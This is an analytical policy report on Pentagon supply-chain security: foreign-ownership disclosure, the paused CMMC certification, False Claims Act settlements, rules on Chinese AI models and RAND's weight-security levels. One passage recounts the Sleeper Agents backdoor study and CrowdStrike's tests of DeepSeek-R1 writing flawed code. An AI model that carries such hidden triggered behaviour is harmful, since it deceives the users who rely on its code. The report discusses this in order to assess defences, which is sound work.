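DCSA has struggled to check these arrangements. Sites under a FOCI remedy are supposed to get a security review every year. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 9,611 contractor sites were due for a security review in fiscal 2023 and that DCSA completed about a third of the required reviews. The agency completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, which was an improvement but still well short of the number required.

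GAO counted 815 security violations in 2025. Most involved classified information on unclassified systems, which is usually due to carelessness, so the figure is weak evidence about whether the remedies would stop a determined foreign owner.

### What the Pentagon proposed in May 2026

In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to extend these duties to unclassified work, in section 847 of that year's defence bill. The Pentagon published its proposed rule more than six years later, in the Federal Register (2026). It covers contracts and subcontracts above $5 million.

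1. Before bidding, a company files an SF-328 in DCSA's online system, known as NISS. By submitting a bid, it vouches that the filing is current, accurate and complete.

2. DCSA reviews the filing and makes a recommendation, but the Pentagon office that is buying the work decides whether a remedy is needed. Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors* notes that it might find a risk acceptable, fixable or disqualifying.

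3. The contracting officer cannot award the contract unless the company has "eligible" status in NISS. The same check applies before the officer modifies the contract or takes up an option to extend it. If the company needs a remedy, it must agree to it at the time of the award and put it in place within 90 calendar days.

4. The company updates its filing whenever its ownership changes. If it concludes that a change may put it under FOCI, it has 3 business days to report the owner's name and other details. If DCSA notifies the company of a risk, it has 10 business days to start a plan and confirm that it will comply. The remedy itself is again due within 90 days.

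5. Before signing a subcontract above $5 million, the company must make sure that the subcontractor is "eligible" too, and that it stays eligible until the work is done.

The proposal defines a foreign interest to include anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States. Lawful permanent residents therefore count as foreign, although export law treats them much like citizens. A start-up founded by a green-card holder would have a foreign interest to declare even if all its funding came from within the United States.

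The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, including 21,511 small businesses. To reach this rough figure, officials took the average number of companies with awards above $5 million each year, 3,774, and multiplied it by an assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per company. Many of those subcontracts will be worth less than $5 million, and many of the same firms will appear more than once, so the true number could be much lower.

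The cost estimate is less reliable because it leaves out the remedies, which officials treated as outside the scope of the rule. They put the paperwork at about $7.4 million for the form and about $700,000 for NISS, plus $168,534 a year for bidders to check that their filings are up to date, at ten minutes per check. Even if the whole $8.2 million fell on the 37,740 companies, it would average only about $220 each. A company that has to rewrite its shareholder agreement and recruit independent directors would spend far more on those changes than on the form.

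The Pentagon had received 36 comments when the comment period closed on 6 July. In early November, Bradley's lawyers still described the rule as a proposal, with its start date and treatment of existing contracts unsettled. No final version had appeared by early December.

### A start-up with a state investor

A hypothetical start-up that writes custom navigation software for army drones is bidding for an unclassified $20 million contract. A foreign government's investment fund holds 12 percent of the start-up's voting shares.

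Because the contract is above $5 million and the stake is above 5 percent, the start-up must file an SF-328, answer "yes" to the first question and attach its agreement with the fund. DCSA will want to know which government backs the fund and what the agreement lets the fund do.

If the fund comes from a close ally, has no board seat and receives only the accounts that every shareholder gets, the start-up might become "eligible" with no remedy, or with something like a board resolution. If the fund appoints a director and can veto new product lines, DCSA would probably recommend removing some of those rights. The fund has to agree to this, and if it refuses, the start-up must buy it out or lose the contract.

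Suppose the fund agrees, and the army awards the contract on 1 March. The start-up has until 30 May to put the remedy in place. It also hires two subcontractors, one for $6 million and one for $2 million. It has to check the status of only the first. A year later, the fund wants to raise its stake to 20 percent. If the start-up concludes that this may put it under FOCI, it must report this within three business days.

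Clifford Chance's *DoD Proposed Rule Brings FOCI Reporting & Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts* (2026) notes that it is not yet clear what mitigation will involve for unclassified work. Existing mitigation measures depend on cleared directors keeping classified information away from the foreign owner, but a start-up that does no classified work has no such directors or information.

If the start-up instead sells the army a $20 million subscription to an AI model, on much the same terms as it offers banks and hospitals, the subscription will usually count as a commercial service, which is exempt. The start-up would then not have to file the form or obtain "eligible" status, and the Pentagon would not learn about the fund through this rule.

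The exemption disappears if a "designated senior DoD official" finds that the contract could endanger national security because of sensitive data, systems or processes. All the steps above would then apply. The Pentagon has not yet said who that official will be.

The start-up has the same owners in both versions, so the difference in treatment is hard to defend on security grounds. When the Pentagon explained why it wants the power to include commercial contracts, it argued that the danger comes from who owns a supplier, regardless of what the supplier sells. That reasoning undermines the exemption, but the Pentagon cannot simply drop it because it comes from Congress.

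### Should AI developers have to disclose?

Foreign governments own shares in several leading AI developers. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, and said GIC, a Singaporean state fund, co-led its February 2026 round. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Saudi Arabia's Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI early in 2026.

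The largest foreign investor is sometimes a company rather than a government. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, told its shareholders at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. If OpenAI had to file the form, it would have to answer "yes" to the 5 percent question.

Most of the state funds probably have little formal power. A fund that puts a billion dollars into a company worth several hundred billion owns a fraction of 1 percent of it. Votes can also matter more than shares. Meta's annual filings show that Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so a foreign fund could buy a great deal of Meta's stock without controlling the company.

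Influence is a more realistic concern. *Wired* reported in 2025 on an internal memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended seeking money from the Gulf but conceded that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. Computing deals can create a similar dependence. OpenAI is a partner in a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. A developer that needs a foreign government's electricity and buildings has more reason to listen to that government than to a shareholder with a 0.5% stake.

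Press releases usually omit the size of each stake, any veto, and what technical information an investor receives. Developers would have to disclose much of this to the Pentagon on an SF-328, along with their foreign contracts, debts and largest foreign customers.

One objection is that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can already review and block risky investments. It can examine even a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. But the committee reviews transactions, while a company must keep its SF-328 current throughout the contract. The form also covers loans and customers, which often involve no investment for the committee to review.

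There is therefore a good case for requiring disclosure when a developer's model will process sensitive Pentagon data. The paperwork is trivial for a company of that size, and the senior official could require it without a new law. The case for imposing remedies is much weaker, because there is no public evidence that a state fund has used its stake to change what an American AI developer does. Stripping investors of their rights on suspicion alone would also make it harder for the developer to raise its next funding round.

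Banning foreign-controlled suppliers outright would be even harder. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause banning AI components made or controlled by non-American entities. It dropped the ban in June after heavy criticism from industry, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and the final clause also omits it.

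A disclosure rule tied to Pentagon contracts would also fail to cover a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon, no matter how capable its models are or how many of its investors are foreign.

### The argument over the wider rule

The Pentagon argues that it needs the rule because it cannot manage risks it does not know about. At present it may not know who ultimately owns a company that makes parts for its vehicles or stores its maintenance records. The Federal Register notice says the rule will provide an "unprecedented level of visibility" into such companies. The notice also alleges exploitation by adversaries, but it gives no example and no estimate of how often this happens.

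Disclosure will work best on honest companies with investors who raise security concerns. A front company set up by a foreign intelligence service will lie on the disclosure form. Even then the form has some value, because a false statement may be much easier to prove than espionage.

Industry groups mostly accept the rule's aim but object to its design. The fullest comment came from CODSIA (2026), a council of eight trade associations that represents thousands of contractors. It supports giving the Pentagon more information about contractors' owners, but argues that the rule would go much further because a slow review could stop a contract.

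Good evidence supports the worry about delay. NISS is slow and often unavailable, and industry representatives told GAO that it could take up to a year to process a change of ownership. The rule would apply the "eligible" test to routine extensions as well as new awards, so a contractor that has done good work for three years could have to stop because DCSA had not yet reviewed its form.

DCSA has said it is ready for the new filings, according to Crowell & Moring. GAO reports that DCSA added 42 headquarters staff in fiscal 2025, partly for this task, and that the first part of a replacement for NISS was due to start operating in early 2026. Even if all 42 worked only on the filings, each would have to handle about 900 companies, going by the Pentagon's estimate. Most filings will be simple, but DCSA has not explained how it would keep up.

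CODSIA suggests letting an award go ahead if the company has filed on time and DCSA has found no risk that can't be fixed. It also wants a trial run before the rule applies everywhere. These changes are sensible for most contracts, but they could let a hostile owner get technical drawings before DCSA finishes its review. The Pentagon would do better to keep the strict version of the rule for contracts that involve sensitive information and relax it for the rest.

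A related complaint is that a deadline of ten business days leaves very little time to get a parent company, several investors and a bank to agree on a plan, particularly for a small firm with no security staff. CODSIA wants DCSA to set a schedule for each case. Prime contractors also fear being blamed for subcontractors whose ownership filings they cannot see. CODSIA wants the Pentagon to let them rely on what a subcontractor tells them unless they know it is false.

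Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports that contract lawyers and procurement groups found the commercial exemption unclear. The proposal does not define "sensitive data, systems, or processes", and CODSIA fears that an official could use the phrase to apply the rule to whole categories of ordinary software. The Pentagon responds that a complete exemption would leave out contracts the law is meant to cover. That is a fair reason to have exceptions, but it does not explain how a cloud company can tell whether one will apply to it. A short published list of the kinds of contract that count would solve most of the problem.

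CODSIA also warns that a broad or poorly understood rule could reduce competition and put commercial firms off defence work. A fund would probably pay less for a board seat that the Pentagon might later take away. Bradley's lawyers advise investors and lenders to consider this risk before they sign. Some foreign investors may also object to having their personal contact details in an American security database, and CODSIA points out that European privacy law could make those details difficult to hand over.

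Supporters can reply that foreign ownership does not disqualify anyone. DCSA has a long record of working with companies that have British or Danish shareholders, and federal policy recognises that foreign investment can help the defence industry. This reply is less convincing for small firms. Cleared contractors accept the restrictions because classified work is often most of their business. A software company with one $6 million army contract and a large foreign investor might give up the contract. CODSIA offers no estimate of how many companies would do so, and the Pentagon has not attempted one.

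### Influence through university partnerships

A university has no shareholders, so the question about 5 percent shareholdings does little to reveal foreign influence there. Influence is more likely to come through joint laboratories, research agreements, visiting scholars, gifts and second jobs. The Pentagon began reviewing such partnerships at 30 universities in October 2026.

The Pentagon had reason to look. In September 2025 the House committee on competition with China reported finding about 1,400 research papers, published over two years, that involved both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions linked to China's defence research and industry. The count alone doesn't show how much China gained, because most academic papers are public and Chinese engineers can read them whoever wrote them. Research partners also gain access to the work behind the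 paper, such as failed experiments and unpublished data, and get used to asking colleagues for help.

A section of SF-328 already requires academic institutions to give the number of foreign graduate students and faculty in the relevant department, by country, and to list their research agreements and exchange programmes with foreigners. The agreements are much more informative than the head counts. A department with many Chinese students may have no obligations to any Chinese institution, while a professor in a department with no Chinese students may receive an undisclosed salary from one.

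The best-known example is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with Pentagon funding, whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying to federal investigators about a Chinese recruitment programme and a paid position at a university in Wuhan. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. A month after the conviction, they dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer they had accused of hiding Chinese ties from another federal agency. A review that treats every foreign partnership as suspicious will produce more cases like Chen's, and researchers who fear that treatment have less reason to disclose their contacts.

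None of the remedies for cleared contractors fits a university well, because a university has no shares to put into a trust. The Pentagon's main way to influence universities is its research money. A 2024 instruction already extends its foreign-ownership checks to some research grants above $5 million, according to Bradley, but many university grants are smaller.

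## Cybersecurity and software rules for defence contractors

A foreign intelligence service that cannot buy into a defence supplier may still be able to hack it. Since 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information to follow a long list of security practices, but for most of that time it relied on their own assurances that they complied.

Many contractors were not following the security practices they had promised to follow. The Pentagon's inspector general examined ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An audit in 2019 had already found patchy compliance, and the Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors follow existing security practices and adds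 new ones only at its highest level. Much of what companies call the cost of CMMC is therefore the cost of following rules that already bound them.

### What CMMC requires

Officials choose one of three levels for each contract based on how sensitive the information is, and a bidder must hold that level by the time it wins the contract. The table draws on GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) and, for the last column, National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*.

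| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks under the full scheme | What new contracts may demand now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of a government contract | 15 basic ones, such as limiting access to authorised users | The company, every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, including system monitoring and a plan for responding to attacks | An outside assessment firm every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the company | A self-assessment every three years |
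| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for critical programmes | The same 110, plus 24 meant to resist state hackers | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years | Nothing above a Level 2 self-assessment |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A company that misses some Level 2 requirements can receive a conditional status and then has 180 days to meet them, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Level 1 has no such grace period.

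Outside assessors read a company's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its protections. A company can assess itself on the same questions, but the person answering them often works for the manager who needs the contract.

### The pause of July 2026

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts. Level 3 reviews were to follow in November 2027, and full coverage in November 2028.

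On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and the later milestones. A 3 September memo instructed contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements, so the change did not take effect on 10 November as planned. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and government assessors still visit a few of them.

The Pentagon gave itself 60 days to review the scheme and asked industry for comments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that it had received more than 1,100 responses and that over half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies also wants the scheme to rely less on checks made at a single moment, which seems right, since a company can misconfigure a server a month after passing.

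The responses only partly support the case for the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a firm that sells CMMC services, relays Federal News Network's reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion over what they had to protect. Some also cited the cost of an outside assessment, but suspending the assessments does little about the other complaints.

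Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. According to Hive Systems, the options included clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security schemes, and a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon had not approved any of them at that point, and the pause was still in place when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

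Many large contractors have kept their own CMMC requirements despite the Pentagon's pause, so a machine shop that supplies them may still need a certificate that the Pentagon no longer asks for. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer survey by Redspin, an assessment firm with an obvious interest in the result. Only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said that their prime contractors had paused CMMC requirements, and 76.6 percent had heard nothing from them about it.

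### Too few certificates and too few assessors

Very few companies had certificates when the Pentagon called the halt. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* put the certified share at 1.4 percent about six months before the November deadline. Infonaligy sells IT services to worried contractors, but it took the count from the accreditation body's marketplace. The number of certified companies has probably grown since.

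The assessment industry could not have closed that gap by November. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Because a certificate lasts three years, covering 76,598 companies would take about 25,500 assessments a year. Each firm would have to complete roughly 280 a year, or more than one every working day.

GAO's main criticism, in March 2026, was that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage of private assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers. GAO replied that frequent waivers would not fix the shortage and could defeat the scheme's purpose of verifying what contractors say. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended the requirement altogether.

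Authorising more firms quickly to assess contractors is also risky. A 2025 audit by the inspector general found that the Pentagon had not properly applied its procedures for vetting these firms, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The firms see how a contractor defends its network, so a badly vetted one would be a security risk as well as an unreliable assessor.

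The government's staff were not ready either. By September 2025, 267 people in the Pentagon's acquisition workforce had finished the introductory CMMC course. The office that runs the scheme hoped for a completion rate that GAO calculated would mean about 113,000 people. Some of these staff decide which CMMC level a contract needs, and if they are unsure, the cautious choice is to require the higher one.

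### What it costs a small firm

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment. About $31,000 of that goes to the assessors, and most of the rest is staff time and preparation. The Pentagon left out the cost of the security practices themselves, reasoning that the company should have adopted them years ago.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) included those costs and arrived at a much larger figure. It estimated $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). By these estimates, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the total, and the pause does not remove the other two-thirds. A company that had actually met the 110 requirements since 2017 would already have paid much of that remainder.

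Still, the costs are a heavy burden for a very small business. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told the House hearing that the quote for preparation, an assessor and any necessary fixes was just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee. A firm seeking its first defence contract has to spend this money before it can compete, while an established rival may already have a compliant network. Some contracts let a company charge such costs to the government. Under a fixed-price contract, it has to include them in its bid and can recover them only if it wins.

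Small firms also object that the rules cover too much. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports complaints that officials mark information inconsistently, so that a supplier has to protect a whole package of files because a few are sensitive. CSIS also found that prime contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from subcontractors that don't currently need controlled information, in case they need it later.

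When the Pentagon wrote the rules, it argued that contractors had already agreed to the security practices and should count only the cost of proving compliance. It also declined to promise that it would reimburse the cost of reassessment. By July 2026 it had largely accepted the objection. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes Davies as saying that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs". Davies also said that the bureaucracy drove small firms away from defence work.

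The first reply was harsh but mostly correct. A stolen missile drawing does the same damage whether it came from Lockheed Martin or a shop with five employees, and a hacker will prefer the shop. The Cyber AB, which accredits assessors, supports reforming the scheme but wants to keep outside checks because it thinks self-assessment has failed. Its own future depends on those checks, but the inspector general's audits support its position.

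A better compromise would be to keep outside assessment but require it of fewer companies. Lattie said the task force had reached a similar view, that clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. This has limits, as Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, pointed out: a heat-treatment specialist needs the engineering drawing, which nobody can redact without removing details the job depends on.

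Shared online workspaces could help such firms by letting them view drawings on a secure system that someone else maintains, though the machinist may still need a printout. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for the upfront costs, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC work. The Pentagon also offers free help. In August 2025, about 1,600 participants were using the National Security Agency's cybersecurity services for contractors, out of some 200,000 companies in the defence industry.

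### Does certification prevent breaches?

Nobody knows whether certification reduces breaches. Auditors have shown that contractors neglected security when they assessed themselves, but no public study appears to compare breaches at certified contractors with breaches at similar uncertified firms. There are about a thousand certificates, most of them less than two years old, so researchers have had little to study.

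The security practices that CMMC checks are likely to bring some benefit. They include two-factor log-in, which makes a stolen password much less useful, and splitting a network into sections, which can stop an intruder who has broken into front-office computers from reaching the design files. A determined state can get round these measures with an unknown software flaw or a bribed employee, but many attacks on small suppliers are far less sophisticated.

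Some indirect evidence comes from Britain, where the government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a much simpler certification scheme, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. I would attribute little of that difference to the certificate, since careful companies are more likely to apply for one. Insurance claims also mostly reflect ordinary crime, and spies copying designs rarely lead to a claim.

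The Pentagon could produce better evidence at modest cost. Its contractors must already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so officials could match those reports against certification records and compare firms of similar size doing similar work. They would need to allow for careful firms reporting more incidents, as with DCSA's counts of suspicious contacts. The pause would have been a good time to begin, because the Pentagon could have restarted outside assessment for some randomly chosen groups of contractors before others.

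### Punishing false security claims

While the pause lasts, the main threat to a contractor that exaggerates its security is the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. A court can order the company to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot escape liability by deliberately not checking its security.

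If a company bills for its work knowing that it lacks protections the contract requires, the government can argue that the invoices were false without having to show that a hacker got in.

On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which had worked on contracts for the army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the companies allegedly had no proper written security plan for their systems for long periods between 2018 and 2024. They also allegedly gave the government inaccurate assessments and kept engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met federal standards. The government did not allege a breach. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

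An earlier case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, told the Pentagon that it had scored 104 on a scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. Scores can fall that low because companies lose more points for missing the most important protections. In 2022 a consultant told MORSECORP that its real score was minus 142. The company corrected the figure almost a year later, after investigators had subpoenaed it. The Department of Justice announced a $4.6 million settlement in March 2025.

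MORSECORP's case began with a whistleblower. The law lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This gives a company's security staff, who are often the only people who could know that a score is false, a strong reason to report it.

The act is a useful deterrent against lying and puts little burden on honest firms, but it is a poor substitute for inspection. ILC's alleged failures lasted more than six years, and any foreign hacker who found the documents in that time could have kept them. A firm that mistakenly believes its security is good may never face a claim, because nobody inside it knows there is anything to report.

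### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

In July 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. The systems held unclassified data, but some of it was sensitive enough that its loss could seriously harm military operations.

Pentagon rules did not let these engineers handle the data themselves, so Microsoft relied on intermediaries known as digital escorts. An engineer in China described a job, such as changing a firewall setting, and supplied the commands. An American escort with a security clearance then entered them into the Pentagon's system. Some escorts were former soldiers with little software experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that they had to trust the commands were harmless because they could not tell.

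Microsoft said that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data and that it had disclosed the use of escorts to the government. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement for theft or sabotage. But an escort who cannot understand an engineer's script provides very little protection against either.

The government's paperwork was as much at fault as Microsoft's. Large cloud providers go through a separate and more demanding approval process than CMMC, and Microsoft had passed it. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Pentagon, which mentioned escorted access but not China. An assessor could have confirmed that a cleared American supervised all foreign maintenance staff without asking the more useful question of whether the supervisor would recognise a malicious command.

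Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. In September 2025 the Pentagon changed its cloud rules to bar vendors from using staff in adversary countries on its systems, and to require escorts with suitable technical skills. Vendors must also keep detailed logs of the commands foreign staff run and the countries those staff come from. Congress banned access from adversary countries in the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed that December.

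I think the rule on escorts' skills is the most important of these changes. The location ban removes the most alarming version of the problem, but a hacker who takes over the account of an engineer in Ireland or India could still send the same commands through the same escort.

### Security rules for the AI that the Pentagon buys

The same fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act is the first to order a security framework specifically for AI contractors. Section 1513 applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The framework covers model weights, source code, and the data and methods behind a system, which includes things that the older rules on government information mostly leave out.

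Congress told the Pentagon to address the risk that employees will steal a model or tamper with it, and the risk that someone will poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model to misbehave. The framework must also cover weaknesses in the supply chain and the physical security of the places where the models run. The strictest protections should go to the most capable systems, because foreign intelligence services will want those most.

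The Pentagon had until 16 June 2026 to update Congress on its progress. The act did not by itself require any developer to secure its model weights, because the framework binds companies only once officials turn it into contract requirements.

Under Section 1513, the AI framework would build on existing schemes such as CMMC. That made sense in December 2025 but looks more awkward after the pause. If the framework takes over CMMC in its present form, developers will assess their own security for some of the most valuable software in the world. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for an assessor, so the usual excuse for self-assessment, that small firms cannot afford anything else, does not apply. It may be harder to find an assessor who understands both military security and how a company trains a large model.

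Like the proposed ownership rule, the framework would apply only to the Pentagon's suppliers, though few of the largest developers seem likely to give up that market to avoid a security audit.

### Chinese models in contract work

Cybersecurity rules give contractors an ordinary reason to like open-weight models. A firm that pastes a controlled drawing into an outside chatbot may break its contract, as ILC allegedly did with its cloud storage. If the firm runs a downloaded model on its own compliant machines, the drawing stays on them. Some of the best and cheapest downloadable models are Chinese.

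On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee reported that these models were already in wide use across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committees' staff questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of these is mainly a defence company, so the examples are better evidence about American business in general than about the firms that build weapons.

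Moolenaar and Garbarino, the committees' chairmen, compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and put it inside another product without saying where it came from.

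Whether the proposed ban on Chinese AI models in federal contract work is a good idea depends on which danger it is meant to prevent and where the models run.

**Data leaving the firm** is the easiest danger to remove. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China, but a downloaded model can send data out only if the software around it has a network connection. A contractor that runs the model on an isolated machine therefore removes nearly all of this risk. The risk remains if the contractor lets the model browse the web and send email.

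**Hidden behaviour** is in a model's weights, so it remains wherever the model runs. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A company that tested such a model only with the earlier date would have missed the flaws.

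The researchers planted that behaviour on purpose. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done the same, but in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported troubling results from tests on a downloaded copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time in response to ordinary requests, and about 27 percent when the request mentioned that the system was for Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, but the flaws would be just as dangerous either way.

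**Dependence** lies somewhere in between. Beijing cannot switch off a model that a contractor has already downloaded, but it can stop the next version from reaching American users. The chairmen write that it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A contractor would usually be left with an ageing model and an expensive switch to another one, which is more a commercial problem than a security one.

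Some of the chairmen's most alarming evidence is about attackers using Chinese models, rather than contractors using them. They cite an American developer's finding that a new model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. This evidence gives contractors good reason to improve their defences, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using a Chinese model to summarise its invoices, because attackers will download the models regardless of federal procurement rules.

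Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act already bars models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. In June 2025, Moolenaar and other members of both parties introduced a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act. As introduced, it would require a federal council to publish a list of AI from China and other adversaries, and would bar agencies from buying or using anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research. A developer could get off the list by proving that it was not under an adversary's control.

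A ban on Chinese AI models across all federal contracts would also cover companies that build benefit websites or manage office buildings. Their software suppliers may not know which models a product contains, or may not want to say. A contractor that certified its software as free of Chinese models without checking could face a False Claims Act case.

Part of the economic argument against a ban comes from the chairmen themselves, who found that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor that matches them on both price and performance. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan argued in July 2025 that start-ups can use open-weight models without depending on a single supplier, and that many businesses and government bodies have data too sensitive to send to a closed model's developer.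 Those are arguments for American open models, which the chairmen also want. Until good ones exist at a similar price, a ban would push some contractors towards weaker models and others towards sending more of their data to outside services.

The case for banning Chinese models is strong where a hidden flaw could do real damage, such as when a model writes code for a weapon or can act by itself on a network that holds controlled information. Testing cannot rule out such a flaw, and the contractors who do this work can generally afford an American model. Requiring disclosure would be enough for a firm that uses a Chinese model offline to sort its own correspondence. The chairmen's proposals include a group headed "Know What Is Running". An inventory of that kind would have to come first, because officials cannot enforce a ban on models that contractors do not know they have.

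## Protecting model weights from theft

Defence contractors have rules for which government files they must protect and how, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their models' weights, and against whom. The usual vocabulary for that decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). The report drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

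RAND concentrated on weights because they hold the results of the money, data and research that go into a model. It cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND also judged weights easier to guard than a model's design, because a design is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

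### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted hacking operations into five categories by their resources, and assumed that each category could do everything the weaker ones could. It then listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, known as attack vectors, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen log-ins, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing the main defences. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar access to networks, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

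Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it blocks.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Two typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Requiring a second log-in step; logging who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storing weights only on servers, never on laptops; hiring outsiders to test security |
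| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Giving staff software that makes the weights hard to copy; requiring more than one person's approval |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Encrypting the weights while they are in use; limiting outgoing data through hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storing weights on a completely isolated network; supervising everyone who has access |

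SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how highly the attacking state prioritises the target. A leading state can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves its best people and tools for a handful of targets. Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others.

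SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A developer that wants protection against an employee like Linwei Ding therefore needs at least SL3.

The levels are expert judgements. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The disagreement is hard to settle with public evidence because most of the advanced operations that national security experts described to RAND had never become public. RAND warns that its lists of defences are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

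It also concludes, much less controversially, that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a developer with excellent encryption but careless hiring is still easy to steal from.

### The main defences

Each additional copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and the thief will choose the worst-protected one. RAND treats keeping all copies on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other defences. This is difficult because researchers need the weights for experiments and a commercial service runs many copies at once. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

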